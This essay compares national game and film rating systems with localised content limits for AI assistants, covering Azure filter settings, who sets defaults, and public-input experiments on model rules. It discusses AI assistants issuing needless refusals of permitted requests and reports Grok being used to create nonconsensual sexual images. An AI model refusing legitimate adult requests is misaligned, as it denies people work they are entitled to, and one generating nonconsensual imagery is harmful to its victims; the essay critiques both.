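Suppose a developer has made a cartoon farming game that is mild enough for the lowest rating in both Europe and Australia, and is thinking of adding one new feature. The result depends on PEGI's criteria from June 2026 and on the Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Computer Games 2023* (2023), which took effect in September 2024:

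| Feature added | PEGI | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Special offers with a countdown timer | 12 | G |
| Card packs with unknown contents, sold for real money | 16 | M |
| Chat with no moderation and no way to mute, block or report anyone | 18 | G |
| An illegal drug that makes the farmer work faster | 18 if the game glamorises the drug | Refused |

The developer would describe each version only once. If the developer answers that players can buy random items, the game gets an age rating of 16 under PEGI's rules and advice for parents under the other board's. Neither board has to accept the other's view of card packs. PEGI chose 16 even though the academics it consulted noted that there was no hard evidence of harm.

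PEGI rates the game with open chat above the one with card packs. Australia does the opposite because its guidelines have no rule about chat, though it may add one. In a submission about the guidelines, the Classification Board (2026) proposed considering minimum ratings for features such as online chat. It also wants rewards to be one factor among several, without automatic consequences, so the drug version could stop being refused automatically.

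Changing one country's rules can quickly affect the ratings of thousands of games there. Australia's 2024 guidelines introduced minimum ratings of M for games with paid random items and R 18+ for games with simulated gambling. In 2024–25, the IARC tool gave 7,501 Australian R 18+ ratings, up from 1,944 the year before, according to the Classification Board. M ratings rose by 32%, while PG and MA 15+ ratings fell. The increases in M and R 18+ ratings are what the new minimums would produce, though developers may also have released different kinds of games that year.

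Such changes work only if the questionnaire already covers the relevant feature. PEGI can move older games with paid random items to 16 because it knows which games sell them. It can't do the same for games that pressure players to return every day, because no database records that feature. Adding questions also takes time. From 1 June, PEGI applied its new criteria to games submitted to it directly, but the criteria reach IARC gradually through a new version of the questionnaire (PEGI, 2026).

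### *Silent Hill f* and other failures

Press Start (2025) reported that in March 2025 Australia's classification database listed the horror game *Silent Hill f* as refused classification and gave the IARC tool as the source. The Classification Board then removed the entry, dated 14 March, and said it would publish a decision before the game's release. Australian Classification's *Silent Hill f* page now lists the game as MA 15+ with the advice "Strong horror violence", and grades each type of content separately. The Board publishes such grades for its own decisions, and classification tools don't supply them, so the Board evidently rated the game itself.

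The gaming site Stevivor wrote that the tool had probably made an error, but the Board didn't confirm this. The Board found moderate drug use in the game, and Australia refuses any game that ties illicit drug use to rewards. One mistaken answer about drugs could therefore have caused the refusal, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Australian law treats a tool's decision as the Board's own, so the refusal would have kept *Silent Hill f* even from adults. The ESRB allowed the game with an M rating, for ages 17 and up (ESRB, *SILENT HILL f*). Journalists noticed the refusal because many people were waiting for the game. The tool refuses hundreds of games a year, and a small developer whose game was wrongly refused would be much less likely to attract attention.

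Steam had a similar problem with Indonesia's new rating system in April 2026. It showed *Call of Duty* as 3+, the farming game *Story of Seasons* as 18+, and *Grand Theft Auto V* as refused, according to Niko Partners' *Indonesia Game Rating System Heavily Criticized on its Rollout*. VOI's *Valve Admits There Was Miscommunication with Komdigi Regarding Game Ratings from IGRS* reports that Valve, which owns Steam, blamed a technical error and miscommunication with the ministry and removed the ratings. The ministry said the ratings came from publishers' own declarations, which it hadn't verified, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia's Komdigi clarifies Steam game ratings amid public backlash*.

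No plausible local standard would rate a war game 15 years lower than a farming game, so people spotted this mistake within days. A less absurd error could pass for a cultural difference. An assistant that refuses a request under a local rule should therefore tell the user which rule it applied, so that people in that country can tell if the rule doesn't exist or doesn't fit.

### How often streaming tools match the board

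Streaming companies also produce national ratings from descriptions of their content. In Britain, Netflix staff tag each title by hand, an algorithm turns the tags into a rating, and the British board audits the ratings, according to the BBFC (2019). Spherex, which rates films for other distributors, uses its tool on content supplied to more than 100 countries, according to the Australian Government.

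The best published comparison of a tool with a board is Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019). The Classification Board watched 66 titles, chosen at random from those the Netflix tool had rated in 2018, and gave its own ratings:

| Netflix tool's rating | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the Board's | 49 | 74% |
| One category higher | 13 | 20% |
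| One category lower | 4 | 6% |

With so few titles, the true rate of exact agreement could be anywhere from about 63% to 83%. The monitoring also didn't measure how often two panels of Board members would agree, so it's unclear how much better a tool could do.

The government's headline figure was 94% because it counted borderline cases rated one category too high as successes. That makes sense for a system meant to protect viewers from surprises. It would be a serious mistake for a company to test refusals this way, because many needless refusals would count as correct. The company should report needless refusals and missed violations separately.

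The Board replaced 53 of the 66 decisions, but 36 of those changes concerned only the content advice. Such changes can be tiny. Netflix complained in its *Submission* to a government review that the Board had recommended changing "Coarse language, nudity" to "Coarse language and nudity". The pattern was similar in 2024–25, when the Board closely checked 46 Netflix decisions and changed 32, but changed the rating itself in only ten. As with its IARC checks, the Board had picked titles that looked doubtful.

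Two titles from the random sample show that a tool can misidentify content or give too much weight to content it identifies correctly. The tool rated the series *Chasing Perfection* PG for mild violence, but the Board found no violence in it and chose G. The tool and the Board both noted predatory animal behaviour in *Saving Sirga*, a series about a lion, but the tool chose M and the Board chose PG.

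This difference matters more when many countries' ratings depend on one description. A false report of violence could raise a title's rating in all of them, while a badly set Australian rule affects only Australia. A company would have to test its descriptions against the content and its local rules against the judgement of people in each place, because a single agreement rate would mix the two kinds of error.

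### The same design in an assistant

An assistant could first describe a request and its draft reply, then look up the limits for the user's location. Suppose it scores each sensitive topic from 0 to 6. Let *x*ₖ be the score for topic *k*, and *L*ₖ the highest score that the local rules allow. The assistant gives the full reply if

*x*ₖ ≤ *L*ₖ for every topic *k*.

If violence is over the local limit, the assistant tones it down and leaves everything else alone. It refuses only if this would remove what the user wanted.

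The novelist's clown scene might score 6 for violence and 0 for sex. The assistant writes the whole scene in a country where the limit for violence is 6, but cuts away before the worst detail in a country where the limit is 4. Local limits on sex don't affect the scene. Its scores are the same in both countries, so the company can change one country's limit without retraining the model.

The description would need more than scores, because a company would also want to know whether the text is fiction or factual advice, whether it depicts a real person, and whether the user is a child. With only a score, the company would treat a court's summary of a murder the same way as a pulp novel with the same details.

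The Board had time to replace its refusal of *Silent Hill f* before the game came out, but a user who asks a chatbot for a scene gets the refusal at once. Since one wrong field in a description can cause a refusal, the assistant should check the description again before refusing an adult. It could skip this check for small changes, such as leaving out a swear word.

Updating the rules takes work even when they are kept separate from the model. Netflix says it needed more than four months to build, test and introduce one update to its Australian tool, and that update mainly concerned new wording for content advice. A company with rules for 100 countries would have to repeat such work often or let some rules go out of date.

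OpenAI's promise about localisation would rule out most of this design in ChatGPT, but not in deployers' products.

### Cloud filters with separate limits

Microsoft already sells part of this design, a filter that runs alongside the AI models hosted on its cloud service. *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), each with four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. The filter checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply, and by default it blocks content of medium or high severity in all four categories.

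Deployers can change the limits. In documentation from December 2025, Microsoft set out who may do so:

| Filter setting | What passes | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safe content only | Any customer |
| Medium (the default) | Safe and low severity | Any customer |
| High | Everything below high severity | Any customer |
| Partly or fully off | More, or everything | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

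Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. The company is stricter with the AI functions it offers to developers of Windows apps, who could tighten the default but not loosen it as of May 2026, according to Microsoft.

Separate limits for each category allow combinations that a single strictness control can't produce. Suppose a sex scene and a fight scene both have medium severity. A deployer following Scandinavian film ratings would allow the sex scene and block the fight, while one following Singapore's might do the reverse. A single control would have to block or allow both because, like a board's cut-offs, it can't change how heavily sex is weighted relative to violence. Software built on such filters can still have a single main control. MuleSoft, which sells tools for connecting business software, offers a default threshold that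 applies to all four of Microsoft's categories.

The four controls also don't cover all the topics that boards judge. Microsoft lists no harm category for drugs, strong language or horror, so a deployer could use the filter to approximate Norway's caution about violence but not Britain's rules on swearing. Microsoft doesn't supply settings for each country. The deployer would have to create them, attach them to separate copies of the model and send each user to the right copy.

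### Finding out where users are

Language is easy to detect but is a poor guide to a user's country. Germany and Austria share a language, but their boards rated *Sex Tape* 12 and 14. English is even less informative because people use it in Australia, Singapore and the United States, and in countries where few people speak it at home. A company that set its limits by language would apply one country's standards to emigrants, students and anyone writing for foreign readers. *IndicSafe* found that the safety of models' replies already varies between South Asian languages, so some users may be getting different treatment without anyone having intended it.

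An internet address is a better guide to location, but users can hide it. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026, people could still reach it by changing their network settings or using a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere (eWeek, *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*, 2026). Local rules remain useful because many people will never try these workarounds, but a determined teenager may get around a limit that still affects a less technical adult.

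Even an accurate location doesn't reveal what a person thinks. Australian Classification says that when the Classification Board's members split over a film, their differences reflect those in the wider community. In a European survey of 5,114 parents whose children play video games, PEGI found that 52% wanted the final say on what their child could play. Another 23% would accept an outside body's restrictions if they could override them, and only 11% would accept restrictions they couldn't override. PEGI is an industry scheme that promotes parental controls, so it has an interest in this result, but the margin is large. The survey suggests using a country's standard as a default that parents can change.

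### The price of local age limits

A company with one worldwide limit at 18 needs to know only whether a user is an adult. If it followed each country's film categories, it might have to know whether a user has turned 12, 15 or 16, and in Singapore also 21. Guessing from a user's behaviour is unlikely to be precise enough to tell a 14-year-old from a 15-year-old. The company would need something closer to each user's date of birth, and many users would have to prove theirs.

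Age checks pose a greater privacy risk for chatbot users than for cinema-goers. A cashier can glance at an identity card and forget it, while an AI company may be able to connect a verified identity with months of private questions about sex, drugs or self-harm. An independent service could reduce this risk by telling the AI company only that a user is over 15, but users would still have to trust another company with their documents.

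PEGI told the June meeting that age checks are part of the solution but that expecting them to keep everyone safe is an illusion. For small differences between local standards, such as whether a 14-year-old may read a crude joke, the benefit of following the local age limit is probably too small to justify collecting proof of age. A company could use broad age groups in those cases and keep stricter checks for material where a mistake would do more harm.

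### Local rules and censorship

A system that can apply any country's rules can also apply a government's unjust ones. Indonesia's game rating system has a refused category for games that contain pornography or real-money gambling, or that break any other Indonesian law, Anime News Network reports. A category that broad lets a government use age ratings to suppress content that has nothing to do with children. Governments can also require rating tools to be able to refuse content, and Australia makes this a condition of approval, according to Australian Classification.

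The choice of which fields to include in an assistant's description of content offers some protection against discriminatory local rules. If the description has a field for how explicit a love scene is, but none for whether the couple is gay, a local rule can limit explicitness but can't single out gay couples. Applying Hungary's "category V" would then require a new field. A company could refuse to add it, or would at least have to make the decision to add it openly.

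This protection has limits, because a government could still demand the field by law, and the company might have to choose between complying and leaving the country. Some useful fields are also dangerous. For example, a system may need to recognise political content to protect it, and a government could then order the company to block that content. Publishing every local rule and the number of refusals it causes would make such orders harder to hide.

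### When two countries blocked Grok

Indonesia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). People had used Grok on the social network X to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent.

Indonesia's communications ministry said it wanted to protect women, children and the wider community from fake pornography, and asked X for an explanation (China Daily, *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images*, 2026). Regulators in Indonesia and Malaysia considered the existing controls insufficient, according to UNB. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to undress them (Abo Marq, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating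 Undressed Images*, 2026).

A board can refuse one film and leave the rest of a distributor's catalogue on sale. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the whole chatbot, so people who used it for homework or translation lost access too. With finer local controls, the two governments might have been able to demand something narrower, such as switching off image editing.

But the dispute is weak evidence for localisation, because other countries had also raised concerns. Any short list of worldwide prohibitions should include sexual images of people who haven't consented. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights, which is an argument for protecting people everywhere.

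A rule based on the user's location would also have failed to protect the victims. If X had switched off the feature only in Indonesia, someone in another country could still have used it to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo and posted the result where her neighbours would see it. Local limits suit content that mainly affects the person who asked for it, such as a gory story. When the harm falls on someone else, that person may live under different rules from the user.

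## Who should set the defaults that deployers inherit

Separate limits for each topic help only the deployers who adjust them. A company that builds a language-learning app for adults may write detailed instructions about grammar but none about swearing, sex scenes or drugs. Its app then follows the provider's defaults on those topics, and the learners can't easily find out who set them.

### How often people keep a default

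No provider seems to have published how many deployers leave its default rules on sensitive topics unchanged. The nearest figures for an AI product concern the choice of model in ChatGPT. Until August 2025, users who wanted a slower model that reasons before answering had to pick it from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the replacement, a router that selects a model automatically. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

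On a typical day before the change, 93% of Plus subscribers used no reasoning model. That fits a strong default effect but doesn't prove one, because a new model arrived and access widened at the same time. Some subscribers may also have tried the menu and preferred quick answers.

In *Do users change their settings?* (2011), the usability researcher Jared Spool describes collecting settings files from Microsoft Word users and finding that fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off in their version because a programmer had filled the file with zeros as a placeholder and nobody had replaced them, but the users Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason for it. A refusal that began as a side effect of training can look just as deliberate to the person who gets it.

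The 5% figure probably understates how often people change a chatbot's defaults. Word's users had to find a menu, whereas a ChatGPT user can override OpenAI's guideline against swearing just by asking it to play a realistic pirate. But people have to know they can ask. Someone who requests a brutal roast and gets a gentle one may conclude that the model can't write a harsher one, when a more explicit request would have worked.

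Deployers can change a provider's default, and users can then ask for something different. Suppose 80% of deployers keep the provider's rule on insults, and 90% of the users of those products never ask for anything different. If all deployers' products are equally popular, the provider's choice determines what 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all users get. These numbers are invented, but the share stays large unless many deployers or many users change the default.

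Some deployers can't loosen the rules they inherit, because only OpenAI can change its rule on erotica and gore, and Microsoft must approve the loosest filter settings. A rule that a deployer can't change is a limit rather than a default, though a deployer who never tries to change it won't notice the difference.

A user whose request is refused has even less information about the cause. OpenAI points out that its products include memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as a model, and any of these could affect a reply. If the language-learning app declines to explain a crude German idiom, the learner can't tell whether OpenAI, the app's maker or an accident of training caused the refusal.

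### Morphine in *Fallout 3*

One country's content ruling can change what people in other countries receive. In July 2008 Australia's Classification Board refused to classify the role-playing game *Fallout 3* because players could take morphine to ignore their character's injuries, and Australian rules didn't allow a game to reward the use of a real illegal drug. The American publisher, Bethesda, renamed the drug "Med-X", and the Board passed the revised game at MA 15+ the next month. Bethesda then confirmed that the Australian version would be identical to the British and North American ones, so players also got the change in countries whose boards hadn't asked for it.

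Bethesda had little reason to do anything else, because renaming a drug cost less than maintaining a separate Australian game. Players also lost little, since Med-X worked just as morphine had. But a publisher could make the same calculation about a more damaging restriction and apply it everywhere, if that cost less than making two versions. A provider that trains one model for everyone faces a similar temptation to apply one country's restrictions to all its users.

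At least everyone involved knew who had refused the game and why. Bethesda could read the objection, fix the problem and apply again.

### Payment companies and adult games

Nobody took responsibility in the same way when adult games disappeared from two online stores in 2025. In July, Valve removed some from Steam and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. About a week later, a smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult titles from search and browsing. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said payment processors had begun to scrutinise the site after a campaign by Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes the sexual objectification of women.

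Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve told journalists that Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors, not with Valve directly. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage the Mastercard brand.

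Both accounts can be true. Mastercard wrote a vague rule, the processors read it cautiously, and the stores removed or hid whatever seemed risky. Each company could say another had made the decision, so the developer of a lawful game had nobody to appeal to. Itch.io soon restored its free adult games to search, which suggests that payment, rather than a judgement about the games, determined what it hid.

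Deployers of AI models depend on other companies. A company selling an erotic fiction tool needs a model provider, usually needs a payment company, and may need an app store. The most cautious of these sets the limit on what the tool can offer. If a model provider relaxed its defaults, its deployers' products might therefore change very little.

### The provider and the "moral police"

Providers choose the defaults now. They know better than anyone else how their models behave, and they can correct a bad rule for every product at once.

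Sam Altman said that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" in reply to critics of ChatGPT's planned adult mode (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He compared the plan to R-rated films, with protection for young people and freedom for adults. One critic, the investor Mark Cuban, doubted that OpenAI could check ages well enough and predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT.

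Altman is right that nobody elected OpenAI, and that is a good reason for it to let adults decide for themselves where it can. But OpenAI can't avoid making some choices for them. If a user asks for a love scene without saying how explicit it should be, the model still has to write something. OpenAI also made a choice for every adult user when it shelved its adult mode in March 2026.

The reported reasons for that retreat don't help another provider decide whether consenting adults should be able to get an explicit story. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes a company turning from risky consumer features to business tools that make money. In testing, OpenAI had also struggled to remove references to bestiality and incest, which is a sensible reason to delay a product.

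OpenAI makes a more careful version of Altman's argument in its account of how it writes the Model Spec. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

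This argument supports following instructions, but it doesn't cover what a model should do without any. OpenAI writes detailed rules for its models. It argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all the decisions about which content to refuse, and people would have no way to debate them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the rules, and a broad group of staff from many departments approves the final text, but they all work for the company whose product and reputation are at stake.

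### When companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic let the public write rules for an experimental chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the national population in age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data. The participants proposed 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements.

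The researchers then had to choose among those 275. A simple vote would have let a large group outvote a smaller one, so they used software to sort participants into groups that voted alike. It found two. For each statement they multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Two invented statements show what difference this makes. Group A is twice the size of group B here, roughly as it was in the experiment:

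| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 87% | 87% | 0.76 |
| Second | 98% | 65% | 87% | 0.64 |

Both statements have the same overall support, but only the first would have passed the experiment's cut-off of about 0.72. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

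The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The models differed in what they declined. The model with Anthropic's constitution refused to say whether the moon landing was faked, while the public's model explained why scientists accept that it happened. But the public's model more often declined to give opinions on political survey questions. Two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common such differences were. In direct comparisons, people found no significant difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points,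 which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the experiment as pointing towards more democratic AI, but objects that a collective constitution is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, since a large group can't simply outvote a small one. It does little for a minority too small to form its own group. If 5% of each of two groups reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily.

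Using countries as the groups would create the opposite problem. With 19 countries, a statement that 90% of people accept in every country scores 0.9^19, or about 0.14. A statement that 99% accept in 18 countries and 10% accept in the other scores only 0.08, even though its overall support is higher, at about 94%, if the countries are of similar size. One country could therefore keep a popular rule out of the constitution, which would be a safeguard if the rule banned stories about gay couples but a nuisance if it protected them.

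For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked a more international group, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, to judge replies. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts. About a third of the people lived in the United States, and all could read English. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average is therefore poor evidence that the public accepts OpenAI's rules on sex and gore. The figure may also be too high, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could have pulled its rankings towards popular replies regardless of the Model Spec.

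The study led OpenAI to clarify that its model may write political content for a broad audience even when it concerns a particular politician or party. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the change. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted political content tailored to individuals, which OpenAI considered too useful for large-scale manipulation. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed for further research and product work.

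OpenAI had a fair reason not to treat the rankings as a vote. Participants judged each reply in isolation, so people who favoured erotica had not been asked to weigh it against children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. But a company can ask participants to weigh these concerns. The BBFC, for example, combines surveys with focus groups, where people can hear each other's reasons. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure it understood what they wanted.

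In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, a dataset showing why participants had preferred some replies to others. It contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, some written by participants and some by the researchers' software. The prompts cover several parts of the Model Spec, including its rule on erotica and gore. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model leave out religious commentary, and another is that it include the Islamic context.

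Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. To test both versions, they had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The reply that better met the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons and placed higher in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. So rules drawn from a crowd can predict its combined ranking fairly well and still be wrong about many people's preferences. However, many of the replies were rewrites of the same popular answer, and people may have had no strong preference between them.

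In each of these experiments, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI stresses that the new criteria are the participants' views, not its own. That disclaimer is honest, but a rating board that consulted the public on the same terms could ignore every result.

### Who else could decide

No candidate is best on every count:

| Who decides | What they know best | Whom they answer to | Whom the decision reaches | How fast they can revise it |
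|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | How the model behaves | Owners, customers and courts | Everyone using the model | Weeks |
| Deployer | The product's audience | Its customers | Users of one product | Hours |
| User | Their own purpose | Mostly themselves | One person | At once |
| National board | How its public judges films and games | Lawmakers, or the industry that runs it | One country | Often years |
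| International body | Where countries agree | Its members | Many countries | Slowly, since members must agree |
| Public panel | What people think after considering examples | Nobody directly | Whoever the organiser applies it to | Whenever it meets again |

Deployers usually know their audience better than a provider does. The maker of a horror-writing tool has good reason to allow gore that would be a bad default for a school. But thousands of small companies can't each study what the public thinks of strong language, and many only want to sell a scheduling tool or a shopping assistant. If a provider left the defaults to them, some would choose carelessly and others would copy the first example in the documentation, even though whoever wrote it hadn't meant to set a default.

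Users can't set a default in the usual sense, because a default applies before they have expressed any preference. But the first time an adult asks for a story without saying how explicit it should be, a provider could have the assistant offer a mild version and an explicit one, then remember the answer. This would suit swearing, gore and sex scenes, which mainly affect the person who asked, but not sexual images of a real person, whose consent the user can't give. Asking before every story would irritate people, so minor matters would still need defaults.

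National boards, unlike providers, have long practice in judging borderline scenes and explaining the results. Their decisions are also more clearly tied to a particular public. But they know films and games better than conversations, and a board with power over an assistant's defaults could extend its country's standard to adults' private requests, which boards have never had to judge. Boards are more useful as advisers on what is likely to frighten or upset children of different ages.

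An international body would at least match the reach of the companies it supervised. But if it tried to agree on how explicit a sex scene may be, its members would weigh concerns differently, as the boards do, and might settle on the strictest rule just to finish the negotiation. The IARC avoids this by sharing a questionnaire and letting each board keep its own standard. An international body could likewise set rules about procedure, such as what a provider must publish, and leave most content unregulated. It could start from the guidance Kembery and colleagues have proposed for writing and implementing model specifications, which includes recommendations for companies and governments.

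A panel of the public is the best of these candidates at finding out what people would accept after thinking about a case. It can also consider requests that no board has seen. But its members don't have to live with the consequences of a bad decision, and nobody can vote them out. The organiser can also steer the result by choosing the participants and prompts. Panels therefore work better as a source of evidence and public recommendations than as the final authority.

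### How boards make contested standards answerable

People who disagree with a board can still read its rules and challenge its decisions. Most of this could carry over to AI, because it doesn't require anyone to agree about sex or violence. OpenAI already does some of it:

| Feature | Example from a board | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Australia's classification guidelines | The Model Spec, with a list of changes |
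| Reasons | The Australian review of *Gladiator II* | Reasons for its rules, but no written decision on each refusal |
| Appeal | A fresh panel reviews the rating | Appeals against enforcement of its usage policies, with no clear route for one declined request |
| Public research | The BBFC's consultation of 12,000 people | Studies of about 1,000 people, with published data |
| Scheduled review | New BBFC guidelines every four to five years | Frequent revisions, mostly prompted by problems or new products |

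OpenAI does best at publishing its criteria. In February 2025, it put the Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone can copy and adapt it. It said that version was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. It also stopped writing a blog post for every update, so deployers have to check the website for changes. Since then it has published test scenarios that let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the rules, a check that is easier to repeat than most of what rating boards offer.

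Individual refusals are harder to explain. A board can write several pages about one film, but an assistant can't do that for millions of requests. It could give one sentence that identifies the rule and says who can change it. A writing tool could tell a novelist that its maker has switched off graphic violence and that another product may allow it. The novelist would then know whom to complain to, unlike the developers of the hidden games on itch.io.

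Appeals could work the same way on a small scale. Most people who get a needless refusal will rephrase the request or give up, so a human review days later would be useless to them. But a reviewer could sample complaints, decide whether the model had applied the rule correctly, and publish the cases that exposed a bad rule, which would help people who made similar requests later.

Scheduled review would also catch mistaken refusals that nobody reports. OpenAI revises the Model Spec when people report a problem, when its staff notice one or when it launches something new, so without an expiry date like Germany's, it may never reconsider such a refusal. Frequent revision can cause problems too. In October 2026 OpenAI removed sections telling its models to love humanity and be curious, and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that these were not matters of style. With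 a fixed consultation period before each revision, people could have made that case before the change took effect.

Other companies have parts of the same system. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and its 2023 experiment gave the public a larger role in drafting than OpenAI's study did. Meta has asked parents about Instagram posts, though not about AI replies. None of these arrangements gives an adult an independent second opinion on a refused story, the part of a board's procedure that most directly protects the person it turns down.

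### A possible division of decisions

Who sets each default could depend on whom a mistake would hurt. The provider would control a short list of worldwide prohibitions, such as sexual material involving children, because a deployer that switched one off would endanger people who never use its products. Legislators could add to the list, and the provider would publish each addition with the law that requires it.

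The provider would write the defaults for adults, but would have to consult a standing panel drawn from many countries. The panel would judge borderline requests and the actual replies to them, hear arguments about risks to others, and publish its recommendations. The provider could reject these only if it gave its reasons publicly, and the question would automatically come up again after a few years.

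Boards would advise on age groups for children, and parents could change the result within limits. Most parents in PEGI's survey wanted the final say. Deployers could be stricter or looser than the provider's default where the material mainly affects the person who asks for it, as long as they told users what they had changed. Adults would choose for themselves within the deployer's settings.

The novelist's clown scene shows how this would work. The maker of the horror tool allows extreme gore, and the novelist asks for it. If the model still ends the scene before the knife appears, its reply has to identify a provider rule as the reason. The novelist complains, and an independent reviewer finds that the rule's exception for art should have covered the scene. The provider then corrects the model or explains publicly why it won't.

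The most serious objection is that the provider would still control nearly everything. It would pay for the panel, choose the reviewer and write the rules that both apply. It could reject a popular recommendation, as OpenAI did with erotica, and repeat its reasons each time the question came up. It could also abolish the arrangement in a bad quarter, whereas Australia's Classification Board can't abolish the Review Board over a decision it dislikes. On this view, the arrangement would mainly make a company's choices look more legitimate than they are.

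Publishing reasons would limit this only if someone could act on them. Customers can switch providers, but that helps little if most providers choose the same cautious default or depend on the same payment companies. A binding commitment would be stronger, but if it fixed the content, as Meta's agreement with the American attorneys general would, it could stay in force after the values behind it had changed.

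It would be safer to bind the provider to the procedure and leave the content open. A law or contract could require the provider to publish its rules, fund a reviewer it can't dismiss, and answer the panel's recommendations by a deadline, without specifying how much gore a horror story may contain. The provider could still keep an unpopular default, but it would have to defend that choice in public to people who had seen the same examples and whose jobs did not depend on agreeing.
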